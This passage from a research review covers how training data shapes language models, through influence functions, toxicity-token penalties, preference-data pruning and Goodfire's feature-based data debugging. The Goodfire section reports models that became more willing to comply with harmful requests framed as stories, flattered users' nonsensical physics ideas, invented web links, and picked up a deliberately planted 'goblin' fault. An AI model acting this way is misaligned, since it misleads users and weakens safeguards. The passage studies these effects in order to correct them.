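*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) compares influence scores with random selection as ways to choose examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from a pool of about 270,000. Adding up ordinary influence scores led to worse results than random choice on most of the seven tasks. A version that accounted for interactions between examples beat random choice on all seven. Scoring examples one at a time therefore seems to be part of the problem, as it was with the two copies of C.

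Deletion may fail for a different reason when the behaviour is a broad habit. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to stop an OLMo model from using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the examples that seemed most responsible generally worked no better than removing random ones. If a model already has a habit before fine-tuning, or if thousands of ordinary conversations encourage it, no small set of examples is responsible. Luo and colleagues' rewriting can still work because it teaches the model a new behaviour and doesn't depend on removing the source of the old one.

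### Penalising toxic words

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began with a similar failure. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of web text, deleted the examples that most influenced its toxic outputs and trained it again. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

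They then changed both the selection and the edit. To avoid selecting common words, they subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, much as *Under the Influence* did with pairs of sentences. They selected about 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of influential ones. Finally, instead of deleting these tokens, they trained the model to make them less likely:

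$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T}\log p_j \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T}\log p_j$$

T is the set of selected tokens in a training text, and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. When λ is 0, training ignores the selected tokens. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives those tokens a weight of -1, so their method is a form of reweighting that goes further than deletion.

To measure toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt, took the most toxic one and averaged its score over all prompts. For a model with 410 million parameters, the results were:

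| Treatment | Toxicity, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Replace texts that a toxicity classifier flags | 0.36 |
| Ignore the selected tokens | 0.30 |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 0.14 |

Better selection seems to account for much of the improvement, since just ignoring the chosen tokens worked better than filtering whole texts. Adding the penalty halved the remaining toxicity. Across four models, the full method reduced toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5.

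The researchers found side effects. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.7% to 44.5%. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 17.8 to 23.0. When they applied the penalty while further training finished models, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 with almost no loss of fluency.

The main comparisons include filters and other ways of reducing toxicity, but no test that penalises a random 2% of tokens. Such a test would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of tokens. Random penalties are unlikely to remove toxicity so selectively, but they might lower the score by damaging the text.

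### Pruning human preferences

A small experiment on preference data, where a person chooses the better of two responses, included the random control but found a much smaller benefit. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries to predict these choices. They estimated each pair's average influence on 100 validation pairs, deleted the most harmful training pairs and retrained the model.

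Deleting 10% of the pairs improved accuracy by up to 1.5% over training on all the data, and did better than deleting random pairs. The gain over the full data was not statistically significant. With only 1,000 test pairs, chance can easily shift accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points.

Removing the examples that seemed most helpful had a larger effect than removing the supposedly bad ones, which gained little. Removing the 30% of the data that seemed most helpful lowered accuracy to about 56% when examples were ranked by influence scores, and to the level of guessing when they were ranked by a simpler comparison of gradients. So the rankings did contain useful information. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias didn't test whether pruning changed the model in other ways. They had also removed the original posts to save computation, so the model judged summaries without seeing the posts.

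### Predicting what preference data will teach

The company Goodfire tries to find problems before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examined Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the OLMo models. The study used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the chosen response in each pair over the rejected one.

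Their system uses a sparse autoencoder instead of influence functions. This second network breaks the model's representations into many separate features, which the researchers group into concepts. They then compare how often each concept appears in chosen and rejected responses. If refusals of harmful requests appear more often among the rejected responses, for instance, training will probably make the model refuse less.

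Across groups of features, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model's responses changed, compared with 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. The researchers measured these changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures don't show how well the predictions would work on other prompts.

The system found pairs in which the chosen response went along with a harmful request because it came in the form of a story. As predicted, models became more willing to comply with harmful requests after training on Dolci. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's announcement of the method, reports that training on the corrected data restored refusals. Goodfire is building the method into a product, and the paper's results are more mixed. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping improved safety fairly consistently without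 more refusals of harmless requests. It leaves the examples alone and subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here r is the original reward for response y to prompt x, and s measures how strongly the response expresses the concept. A larger λ can shift the model's behavior further than deleting the relevant pairs could, because deletion only stops the model from learning from them.

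Bhalla and colleagues checked carefully for side effects. They measured general accuracy and found that attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced emoji and tables too. They mainly compared their results with the model before preference training and the model trained on all the pairs. These comparisons show whether a behaviour changed, but measuring how much the choice of pairs contributed would require a comparison with filtering the same number of random pairs.

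The researchers also planted a fault by making some of the training responses talk about goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of test questions, and all four corrections they tried greatly reduced this. Naturally occurring faults were harder to fix. The researchers tried to correct four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics and inventing web links. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

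Another of the four was writing an odd kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die from the smell. Filtering out examples of questionable fan fiction did not fully prevent the model from learning to write it. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of such examples, which the filter had left in place, in the data from an earlier stage of fine-tuning.
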